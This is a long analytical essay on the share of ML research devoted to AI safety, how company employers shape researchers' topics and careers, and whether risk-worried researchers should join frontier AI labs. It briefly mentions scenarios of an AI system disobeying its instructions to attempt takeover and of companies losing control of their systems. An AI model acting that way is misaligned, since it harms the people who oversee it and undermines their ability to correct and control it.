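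*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 2,328 safety papers, identified by a language model, among all papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only nine papers were about control and five about model organisms, so the topics that companies had neglected in the earlier survey were also rare among everyone else at these conferences. The count leaves out preprints and blog posts, where researchers also publish such work.

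The same count depends heavily on how one assigns credit. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107. A doctoral student's paper with a co-author at Google DeepMind is partly a company paper, and the student may have chosen the topic because the co-author suggested it. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" joint authorship between their two groups, but automatic counts may miss some of it. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints in general, included a manual check of papers for which its software couldn't identify the authors' employers. In later years, a growing share of these papers were joint work by companies and universities.

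Other counts cover the literature without separating employers, and they show how much the definition of "safety" matters. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks that each field studies, they put emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics and sycophancy under safety. A paper on how flattery makes people dependent on a chatbot could go under either. They also found that safety papers almost never used methods that involve the people affected by a system. Strauss and colleagues count ethics and bias as part of safety, so their count for universities includes work that a narrower definition would exclude.

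Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a narrower definition to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Few papers in either field drew on evidence from deployed systems, but the share was lower in safety (0.8%) than in ethics (4.8%). Safety papers also drew on data from participants less often (1.1%, compared with 9.8%). This is partly because most research on discrimination and similar harms counted as ethics under the definitions used.

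Strauss and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed version of their study, attribute the companies' declining interest in deployment research partly to concern about existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or its future. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. At conferences, then, papers about catastrophes are too few to explain why deployment gets so little attention. Concern about catastrophe may still have drawn people into interpretability and alignment training, which were far more common.

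### Why deployment gets so little attention

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) comes closest to counting research on chatbot dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers in the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences, and found 10 on how AI affects people's thinking or mental health. They found only two on addiction to AI, and none on people losing skills because they rely on it. They also searched the technical reports and model documentation of seven American and Chinese developers, where these problems got much less attention than hate speech, violent content or weapons. They did not search psychology journals or conferences on human-computer interaction, so their count probably understates how much universities publish on these problems.

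Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several reasons, which they admit rest largely on their own judgement. A company has to obey laws on illegal content, but may lose money if people use its chatbot less. Violent content is visible in a single reply, whereas dependence can build up over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless. Academics who need publications prefer problems where they expect quick progress, and many study whatever the companies are working on.

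Limited access to data is another obstacle for outside researchers. A model can behave differently in a product than in a laboratory because the company adds instructions, filters and search tools. A business that builds its own chatbot on the same model may leave out some of the safeguards. The developer has records of how the model behaves in use, while outsiders mostly have press reports of failures and a few old collections of conversations. Only four papers in Strauss and colleagues' database were about moderation and filtering, although companies use both every day.

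Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share records from high-risk uses in tiers. Approved academics would get limited samples with privacy protection, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because the records might reveal harms they could be sued for. The plan would make it much easier to study bias or false medical advice. It might help less with studying dependence, since a researcher would need to follow the same people for months, and longer records are easier to trace to a person.

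### What papers can't show about private research

A company can study a risk thoroughly and publish nothing about it, because reviewers object or nobody has time to write a paper. A count of papers would have missed any research that Andrea Vallone did at OpenAI on users' attachment to ChatGPT unless the company published it. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, although companies describe much of their testing there. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to testing and users' feedback.

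Measures of a company's safety research also depend on which of its publications are counted. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that the share of safety work among Anthropic's posts had fallen steadily, but a reader pointed out that the count had missed many safety posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. Writing about how organisations govern AI also varies by where it is published. Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Ai Governance*, found that academic papers tend to emphasise principles and decisions made before deployment, while reports published outside academic journals more often deal with oversight afterwards. Counting only academic papers would therefore understate how interested the people who oversee deployed systems are in deployment.

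The papers that companies do publish may also be unusually academic. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, and suggests that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. These findings cover AI in general, but if they hold for safety, comparing publications understates how much company and university research differ.

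To find out what companies study in private, an outsider would need records of how much staff time and computing power each project used. METR's unfinished check at Anthropic would have provided some of this information.

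## Do employers change what researchers do, or hire people who already differ?

Employers probably do both, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the somewhat different kinds of safety research that companies and universities publish. This matters to a researcher choosing between them. If a company steers its staff towards certain problems, joining it would change what she works on, but if it instead attracts people who already preferred those problems, she could carry on much as before.

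Suppose 100 people finish their doctorates in the same year. Half want to test models for dangerous abilities, and half want to study how chatbots affect people. A company hires 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and the other 50 go to universities. Everyone works on the subject they wanted and publishes two papers a year. Each year, the company publishes 100 papers, 80 of them on testing, and the universities publish 100, 20 of them on testing. The gap of 60 percentage points is entirely a selection effect, because nobody changed subject.

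Now suppose the company also tells five of the ten people who wanted to study chatbots' effects to work on testing instead. Its share of testing papers rises to 90% and the gap grows to 70 points, 10 of which come from the company's orders. Someone who only counts papers can see the 70-point gap but can't tell how much of it the orders caused.

Applicants and employers choose each other. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) therefore treat scientists' careers as a match between what scientists can and want to do and what companies and universities need from them.

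### When should a company direct the research?

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives an economic reason to expect universities and companies to do different work. In its model, a university promises scientists that they can choose how to pursue an idea. A company can't credibly make that promise, because its owner will always want to direct scientists to the most profitable work. Scientists value the choice, so the company has to pay them more.

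A line of research has several stages and earns money only if all of them succeed. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which may complete the stage, or an alternative that doesn't advance this line. Neither the scientist nor the employer knows which approach the scientist will prefer until the scientist sees the results of the previous stage.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
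|---|---|---|
| k | Number of stages | 3 |
| V | Value of the finished product | $4 million |
| p | Chance that the practical approach completes a stage | 0.5 |
| α | Chance that the scientist prefers the practical approach | 0.5 |
| R | Pay the scientist accepts with full freedom | $100,000 |
| z | Extra pay the scientist wants for work they like less | $400,000 |

The university pays R. The company always orders the practical approach, which the scientist will dislike with probability 1 − α, so it has to pay R + (1 − α)z, or $300,000 in the example. With one scientist working on the last stage, the expected profits are

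company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

university: αpV − R

The university's chance of success is lower because its scientist takes the practical approach only some of the time. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the company does better when (1 − α)pV is greater than (1 − α)z, which simplifies to

pV > z

The company is therefore the better home when the expected gain from practical work exceeds what the scientist would want for doing it unwillingly.

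Success at an earlier stage earns the right to attempt the next stage, not V. That right is worth the higher of the two expected profits at the next stage, so we can work backwards from the last stage.

| Stage | Value of completing it | Company's expected profit | University's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4,000,000 | $1,700,000 | $900,000 |
| 2 | $1,700,000 | $550,000 | $325,000 |
| 1 | $550,000 | −$25,000 | $37,500 |

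At stage 1, the company pays $300,000 for a 50% chance of gaining $550,000, so it would expect to lose $25,000 by running all three stages. The university pays $100,000 for a 25% chance of the same gain, which leaves an expected gain of $37,500 if a company takes over after that stage. If the university ran all three stages, it would expect to lose $68,750. The research is therefore worth doing only if it starts at a university and moves to a company after the first stage.

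In this model, success is worth less the further a stage is from the finished product, so it is never worthwhile for a university to take over from a company at a later stage. A longer line of research strengthens the case for starting in a university, while a more valuable product or a smaller z makes it worthwhile to move to a company sooner.

For safety research, the weak point in Aghion and colleagues' model is V, the payoff from a finished line of research, because they assume that the company's owner cares only about money. A method for proving that a model won't deceive its users could be worth a great deal to the public but earn its developer little. The company would then move its scientists to something else, even if the method were nearly finished.

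Another version of the model allows the alternative approach to start new lines of research. Suppose it has a 10% chance of starting one worth $1 million at a university but nothing to the company, because it is too far from a product. This raises the amount the company must beat by $100,000, so p times the value of success has to exceed $500,000 instead of $400,000. In this version, companies therefore develop an idea more narrowly than universities would. As support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its main line of business. They admit this is hardly a sharp test. The study also included only firms that had succeeded well enough to sell shares to the public, so it would have missed any that changed course and failed.

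Real companies do give researchers some freedom. In a third version of the model, a manager must spend effort learning enough about a project to direct it, and that effort is worth more as the project nears earning money. Companies would then leave researchers alone early on and direct them more closely later. This fits how researchers' freedom shrank at DeepMind and OpenAI once both had products to sell.

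The model doesn't consider that a company might be able to tell in advance who would enjoy its agenda. It could then hire only those people, pay them no premium and give them few orders. Safety organisations seem to try this when they recruit people to run experiments on an existing agenda. Everyone at such a company might truthfully tell a researcher that they work on what they like, but she might not be able to do the same if her interests differ from theirs.

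### How much pay scientists give up to publish

The model depends on scientists accepting less pay in return for freedom, which is hard to check. The best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, so a simple comparison of jobs can make it look as if scientists don't give up any pay for freedom, even if they do.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and looking for a long-term one. Of these, 66 had received more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. He asked whether each employer would let them publish, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether they could continue their own projects.

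Williams (2015), in the MIT lecture notes *Scientific workforce*, explains that Stern's result depended on how he compared job offers. When he compared offers across people, the more scientific jobs paid slightly more, though the difference could have been due to chance. When he compared offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid about 20% less. The result was similar when he left out university jobs, so it doesn't just reflect low academic salaries.

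The sample was small and came from one field more than 20 years ago. The offers may also have differed in ways the survey didn't cover. As Williams notes, scientists may accept lower pay because publications will help them get a better job later, rather than because they enjoy publishing. In either case, an employer that restricted publication would have to offer higher pay.

A 20% pay difference is too small to produce the result in the example above, where the company paid three times as much as the university. For a university to be able to start a line of research one stage earlier than a company could, the company's pay must be more than 1/α times the university's, where α is the share of the time that scientists would choose the practical approach without orders. If universities pay 20% less, companies pay 1.25 times as much, so α must be above 0.8. A company would then seldom need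 to direct its scientists, because they would choose the practical approach more than 80% of the time anyway.

Aghion and colleagues, who read Stern's results as a gap of 20% to 30%, argue that such figures understate the true cost, because companies also have to pay the managers who direct the scientists. They add that Stern could only observe people who would consider both kinds of job, whereas some scientists would not join a company at any salary. This is a good reply, but it also implies that employers attract different people, because the scientists who care most about freedom will all be at universities.

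*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, supports that view. It found that the extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted nothing. People who saw publishing as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than people who saw it mainly as a way to get jobs. Those with more ability or better training also wanted more. A company that restricts publication therefore pays least to hire people who never cared much about publishing. If its staff write few papers, the restriction is only part of the reason.

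Today's pay gaps in AI are often far larger than 20%, but they don't measure how much pay researchers give up for freedom, because companies also pay for scarce skills that their rivals want.

### How one accepted paper can change a career

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on who joins large companies. The study matched about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences with the job histories in their online professional profiles. Three years after earning their doctorates, about 5% of 2005 graduates worked at one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), and 26% held tenure-track jobs. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

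These six firms recruited people who were already different. Each AI paper that someone published before finishing a doctorate was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at one of the firms. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with a higher chance of a tenure-track job. These correlations don't show whether the firms wanted people with AI papers or whether people who wanted to work at the firms chose to write about AI.

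To separate these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used decisions at ICLR, which publishes its reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Whether ICLR accepts a borderline paper depends partly on luck. If two similar people submit similar papers and only one paper is accepted, a later difference in their careers probably comes from the acceptance.

The study covers people submitting to ICLR for the first time who didn't already work at one of the six firms, of whom 5,826 had papers accepted and 11,963 had papers rejected. The main estimates use a smaller group of 5,666 people, calculated from 50,994 yearly observations at nine per person.

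Accepted authors had better papers and somewhat different backgrounds, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, age, education and earlier jobs. They compared how each group's chance of working at one of the six firms changed after the conference. Acceptance raised that chance by 2.4 percentage points without the weighting and 4.4 points with it. The weighted effect was about 3 points in the first year and between 4.5 and 6.7 points in the next two. It was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

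The comparison is good but imperfect, because the accepted papers had slightly higher average scores even after weighting (6.54 against 6.16), and the groups may have differed in ways the data doesn't record. Acceptance could also have encouraged people to apply to a large firm, or let them meet its recruiters at the conference. Still, the result makes it likely that the firms use publications to decide whom to hire, and so that some of the difference between their staff and other researchers exists before they are hired.

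Acceptance also affected men's and women's careers differently. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, it made men 9.4 percentage points more likely to work at one of the six firms three years later, but no more likely to have a tenure-track job. Women were only temporarily more likely to work at the firms, but their chance of having a tenure-track job was about 7 percentage points higher one to two years after the conference. The estimates for women are noisy because the sample included only 728 of them. Employers' preferences, researchers' own preferences, or both could explain the difference.

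### What happens to publications after a move

Miserocchi and colleagues also followed people for five years before and after their first move to one of the six firms or to a tenure-track job. The table compares the change among those who joined the firms with the change among those who took tenure-track jobs.

| Yearly measure | People joining the firms, the year before | Difference five years after the move | Difference as a share of the earlier figure |
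|---|---|---|---|
| All conference papers | 0.495 | −0.282 | −57% |
| AI papers | 0.214 | −0.099 | −46% |
| Other computer science papers | 0.280 | −0.183 | −65% |
| Chance of publishing any work that gets cited | 25.7% | −10.9 points | −42% |
| Chance of a highly cited AI paper | 0.8% | +0.4 points | +50% |

The percentages are large, but most of these people published little to begin with. A difference of 0.282 papers a year is about one paper every three and a half years, and the difference in AI papers is about one a decade. Across everyone who chose the firms over universities, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate a loss of roughly 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other papers a year.

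Comparing researchers' output before and after a move gives better evidence of an employer's influence than counting papers by sector, because a lasting difference in talent or taste would have affected their output before the move too. Most of the gap also opened within two years of the move, which is easier to explain by a new job than by a slow change of interests.

People's plans can change, though. Someone who is tired of writing papers may join a company for that reason, and would have published less wherever she went. Comparing how much she published before and after the move can't show how much of the drop the company caused.

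The comparison group is people in tenure-track jobs, who need to publish to keep those jobs, so the 57% reflects what both companies and universities do. Companies seem to account for much of it, because output fell sharply among the people who joined them and stayed well below its earlier level. Among those who took tenure-track jobs, output fell modestly and then began to grow again.

Miserocchi and colleagues give two more reasons the estimate may be wrong. Researchers who hoped to join a large firm may have published unusually fast beforehand to get noticed. If so, their output would have fallen somewhat even without the move, and the estimate is too high. But this group's output had been rising before the move, and if it would have kept rising, the estimate is too low.

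The difference between the rows may matter more than the total to someone interested in which problems researchers choose. Before people joined the firms, 43% of their papers were about AI. Subtracting the estimated differences from that earlier output raises the share to about 54%. This rough calculation suggests that the move changed the subject of their published work as well as the amount. They also published fewer papers on security, robotics and software engineering. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that the public is losing independent experts who could check whether AI systems are safe.

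Researchers who publish fewer papers may not be doing less research. The study counted only conference papers, so it missed blog posts, reports on new models and anything a company kept to itself. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that much of the decline reflects a shift from public to private research. They cite another study that found researchers who moved to industry patented nearly six times as much as before. A safety researcher might write fewer papers because she spends her time fixing the company's model, which could reduce more harm than the papers would have.

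The findings are also hard to apply to today's frontier companies. The six firms include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The data ends in 2023, so anyone followed for five years after a move must have moved by 2018, before Anthropic existed and before large language models became a major product. Researchers who join a company mainly to make AI safer may also care more than others about publishing warnings, or may face stricter review when they try.

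### Do academics start to work like companies?

An employer can also influence people it doesn't employ. If academics who work with companies adopt the companies' habits, the two sectors will look more alike, even though companies still affect what gets studied.

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) looked for signs of this in 9,253 papers from four areas of AI and in the software released with them. University and other public researchers wrote 79.5% of the papers, company researchers wrote 5.1%, and mixed teams wrote 15.5%.

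University and company teams still worked differently. By Houssard's count, 23.2% of the university teams' papers went from preprint to formal publication, compared with 4.7% of the company teams'. Both figures look low, perhaps because the database missed many conference papers. University teams covered more varied topics and combined them in less common ways. Company teams put more effort into making their software easy for others to use, with more documentation and examples. But university teams maintained their software about as well and answered users' questions slightly faster.

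The mixed teams were closer to companies in their choice of topics and in the share of their papers that reached formal publication (14.3%). They also did best on both of the study's measures of success, which were citations to the paper and the number of users who bookmarked or copied the software. Houssard calls this "asymmetrical convergence", meaning that the two sides' practices grow more alike but companies benefit more. Academics in mixed teams gain resources and attention but give up some of their norms, while companies gain influence over the research and some academic legitimacy.

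That may be right, but the comparison has the same selection problem as the rest of this evidence. Academics who already liked practical, narrower topics are probably more likely to find a company partner. The study also compares different teams rather than following the same academics over time, so it can't show that anyone's practice changed. The differences between purely academic and purely company teams suggest that any convergence has not gone very far.

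None of the papers were selected for being about safety. Joint work could matter a lot in safety research, though, because companies can offer academics access to models they could not otherwise study. An academic might then choose a question the company finds useful without joining its staff, and a study that compared only employees would miss this influence.

### How to find out for safety researchers

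The most useful step would be to survey new safety researchers before they start a job. The survey could ask them to rank the problems they would choose if money and access were no obstacle, and follow-ups could record what they are working on one, two and five years later. If people entering companies already gave different answers from people entering universities, that would be selection. If people who had given the same answer ended up working on different problems at different employers, the employers would be a likely cause.

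Even then, two people with the same plans might differ in ambition or in how easily they can be persuaded to change those plans. Stern's method would help, because many strong candidates receive several offers and researchers could ask them what each employer would have let them study. Companies could also share, in confidence, the names of people they narrowly decided not to hire. Comparing them with people who were narrowly hired would be similar to comparing accepted and rejected authors at ICLR.

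The study would have to record what people work on as well as how many papers they publish. Raters who don't know the employer could sort projects by problem, such as interpretability, pre-release testing or harm to users. The study would also need to include blog posts, preprints and unpublished projects, because otherwise a researcher who had switched from published to unpublished work would look like one who had stopped doing research. To count the unpublished projects, companies would have to open their internal records to outsiders, as Anthropic partly did for METR, and let them publish the totals without approval.

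The hardest obstacle to studying this is the small number of researchers. The most detailed count found only about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025. If half of researchers normally change subject within two years, a study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in that share between companies and universities, at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. A first study could therefore miss a moderate effect. To find one, it would have to follow people for years or measure their work in finer detail.

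## Should people worried about AI risk work at the companies building it?

Some safety jobs at frontier companies are probably worth taking for people worried about AI risk, but the case for most other jobs there is much weaker. People who agree about the danger disagree about whether to work at these companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, and that nobody has an adequate plan to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio has similar fears, but in October 2026 he published an open letter asking researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

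Most people who argue about this in public have a stake in the answer. Holden Karnofsky, who makes the fullest case for joining, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Bengio is asking people to leave, and his nonprofit, LawZero, wants to hire them. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concludes that "it's complicated". The charity's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded.

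### Will the companies build powerful AI anyway?

Many critics see the AI race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down but none wants to go first. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky accepted that joining such a race would be wrong, much as littering is wrong even if one more wrapper makes little difference. But he thinks too many developers don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

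A year later there was new evidence for both views. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, described a coordination problem in which each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. But Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, publicly objected almost at once that preaching doom and centralising control were more dangerous, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). So Karnofsky was right that some developers don't want to slow down, but he went too far in saying the coordination problem explains "almost nothing".

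Developers who refuse to stop matter less the further behind they are. If the leading companies agreed to stop, and the best company outside the agreement was nine months behind, they would have roughly nine months before it caught up. That could be a lot of time for safety research, though the agreement might break antitrust law.

Even if the AI race will continue whatever one person does, she has good reason to join an AI company only if she can do something useful there that she couldn't do as well elsewhere.

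### What can only insiders do?

Bengio grants that company staff have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public. Some work also depends on being inside a company. Carlsmith, for example, helps write the document that describes how Claude should behave, which outsiders can criticise but not change.

Carlsmith raises an objection to his own choice of work. An AI system that tried to take over the world would probably be disobeying its instructions, so better instructions might do little to prevent the attempt. He gives this argument some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying, and expects to learn a lot from seeing how a frontier company operates.

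Plenty of safety research doesn't need inside access, though, and 80,000 Hours notes that governments, nonprofits and universities offer many more promising jobs than they used to. Karnofsky himself thinks outside groups can do just as much good. Some work is also better done from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton doubts there will be political support for restraining AI while only the companies can see what the most advanced systems do. Anthropic's staff might learn of a loss of control first, but their duty of confidentiality would limit whom they could tell. METR can tell more people if the companies give it access.

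A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, makes two further arguments against joining. The first is that one more researcher would hardly improve the odds of making very capable AI safe. This is probably true, but it applies equally to one more researcher at METR or a university. The second is that a company might not let a researcher take an important discovery elsewhere. This argument is better, because a secret method can make one company's models safer while leaving its rivals' models as dangerous as before.

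### Do safety methods spread between companies?

Karnofsky answers that a careful company can develop safety measures so cheap that its rivals will adopt them. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. He compares this with a campaign, funded by his former employer Open Philanthropy, that asked grocers and restaurant chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. Karnofsky thinks they have kept perhaps half of those pledges or more.

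The best evidence that this can happen in AI comes from company policies. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. Governments were also becoming interested in AI risk at the time, so the other two companies may have acted for other reasons.

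A rival is much less likely to copy a measure that puts it at a disadvantage. It might add a filter that customers rarely notice, but if a new test delayed each release by three months, a company that skipped it would gain three months on those that didn't. Karnofsky doesn't deny this. He says reducing the risk to a low level would take government policy, and that companies can meanwhile try out rules that governments might later impose. Someone who joins for this reason should therefore expect to make a dangerous situation somewhat better, and look for work on methods that other companies would be willing to use.

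### Can employees change what a company does?

80,000 Hours advises people not to join a company mainly to change its culture or decisions, and to treat any such influence as a bonus. In the summer and autumn of 2026, staff at several companies tried to use their influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes most of the results.

| What employees did | What the company did | Other possible explanations |
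|---|---|---|
| Asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research | Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the request | Senior executives had signed it too |
| Criticised a pro-AI political group | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million | A growing political backlash against AI |
| Pressed OpenAI to stop resisting regulation | OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California | Executives thought some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it |

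Brockman's reversal is the best evidence of influence, because employees had objected to something specific and a large sum was involved. *What should you do next?*, a careers page for OpenAI staff from the charity 80,000 Hours, also credits employees with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments" about the company's political activities. Employees told Curi that they had helped to change OpenAI's position on regulation, while OpenAI said that its technology and how fast it was advancing had ultimately driven its policy. Both could be true, since employees might have persuaded executives who already had commercial reasons to give way.

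The petition is a weaker test. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated what the signatories wanted. They asked the government for tools that would make a slowdown possible, a request their employers could support without changing any plans. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August, a month after the petition appeared, and described it as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Soon afterwards its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also argued that the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against rogue agents, so he could sincerely have supported both the warning and the new model.

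By early October OpenAI was pausing training, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Staff may have contributed to the pause, but the company had also just had a summer of serious security incidents. The campaigns are reasonable evidence that employees can influence a company's lobbying and political spending, but poor evidence that they can stop executives from building a model they want to build.

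Curi attributes the researchers' influence mainly to scarcity. Companies have offered the most sought-after people pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. But the people whose departure would hurt a company most are often those who make its models more capable. The next model might be late if ten of them threatened to quit, while the same threat from ten safety researchers would embarrass the company but might not delay the release. A worried person who wants to influence executives may therefore have the most influence in a job that speeds up AI the most.

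That influence has limits and may not last. The day before Curi's article appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, for reasons they dispute. If AI takes over more of the research, companies will also have less need to keep individual researchers happy.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

The main argument against joining is that even safety researchers may bring dangerous AI closer, because a safer model is often easier to sell and the revenue helps pay for a stronger one. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT a success.

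Whether a commercially useful safety method does more good than harm depends on how much danger it removes and how much sooner it makes dangerous AI arrive. Suppose a method cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, but its commercial success brings dangerous AI forward by three months. If each month of extra preparation would have cut the chance by 0.2 points, losing three months adds back 0.6 points, and the method is still worth having. If it brought dangerous AI forward by six months, the lost time would add back 1.2 points, and the world would have been safer without the method. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is one reason experts disagree about which past safety research was helpful.

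80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up the field. It adds that delay can also be harmful, because if companies paused work on their methods while the supply of chips kept growing, they might later make a sudden jump, leaving society less time to adapt. This argument would be much weaker if the pause also covered chips. Nor is it a reason to speed up work on a method whose safety benefits are small.

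### Do safety staff make a company look safer than it is?

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and was responsible for the safety reports that accompanied 12 launches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In October 2026, after three and a half years, he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Yet people who read such reports could reasonably take them as a sign that the company was being careful.

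Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

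His case supports the worry that good safety staff can make a company look more careful than they privately think it is. But readers of his reports also learned about risks that OpenAI might otherwise have described less fully or not at all. A company gains some credibility by hiring conscientious people, but it can lose that credibility if they criticize it publicly, as he did. Newspapers took his criticism seriously because he had done the job.

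Carlsmith tried to deal with the problem before he started. He wrote publicly that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction, and that his joining shouldn't be read as approval of everything it does. The company also agreed that he would need its permission only to write about his own work there. This is a good answer for someone with an established readership and enough bargaining power to get those terms. Most new researchers have neither, so outsiders may well take their silence for approval. No one seems to have measured how much safety staff affect the public's or regulators' trust in a company.

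### Does competition override them?

Benton argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He includes Anthropic, his former employer. Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which he attributes partly to luck. Bengio says safety work has not slowed the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

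Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than either. His post announcing it got over 115 million views within days. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentioned three years at the company, but Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there only four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. Curi's description of him as having "publicly blasted" its safety practices is therefore misleading about his evidence. Coxon was making a prediction when he said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He thought people at the company were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on.

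The evidence that competition outweighed safety is firmer at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power the company had promised it. The companies may also face more pressure soon, since Anthropic and OpenAI both spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic has managed to stay competitive while putting safety first, because many good precautions are not very burdensome. That is plausible for the precautions taken so far. The hard case is a precaution that would make a company lose its place at the frontier. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky has said he would want a company to stop if its model could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it was inclined to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or rivals to act, or would only get the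 company laughed at.

It is reasonable to ask what a pause would achieve, but under this rule, the more determined a company's rivals are to continue, the less reason it has to stop. Competition would still determine what happens in the unclear cases that safety researchers are most likely to face. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. Prospective employees would benefit from knowing what evidence would convince its leaders that the time had come.

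### Can people keep their own judgement?

Someone who joins a company to reduce risk may gradually come to think the risk is smaller. 80,000 Hours interviewed people who warned of this, and it advises employees to keep friends outside the company and to be financially and psychologically ready to leave. Equity and a high salary make leaving harder, but colleagues may matter more. A researcher who hears every day from intelligent, likeable people that the company is doing its best will find it hard to keep believing the company is reckless.

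Bengio says this happened to him. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. His account is a useful warning, but he was a university professor at the time, so people can deceive themselves about the value of their work outside companies too.

Coxon described a different kind of drift in a Time interview that Bengio quotes. He said colleagues accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own work as safe as they could, even if they thought there was "a decent chance" of losing control. They still believed in the danger but no longer believed they could do anything about the race itself.

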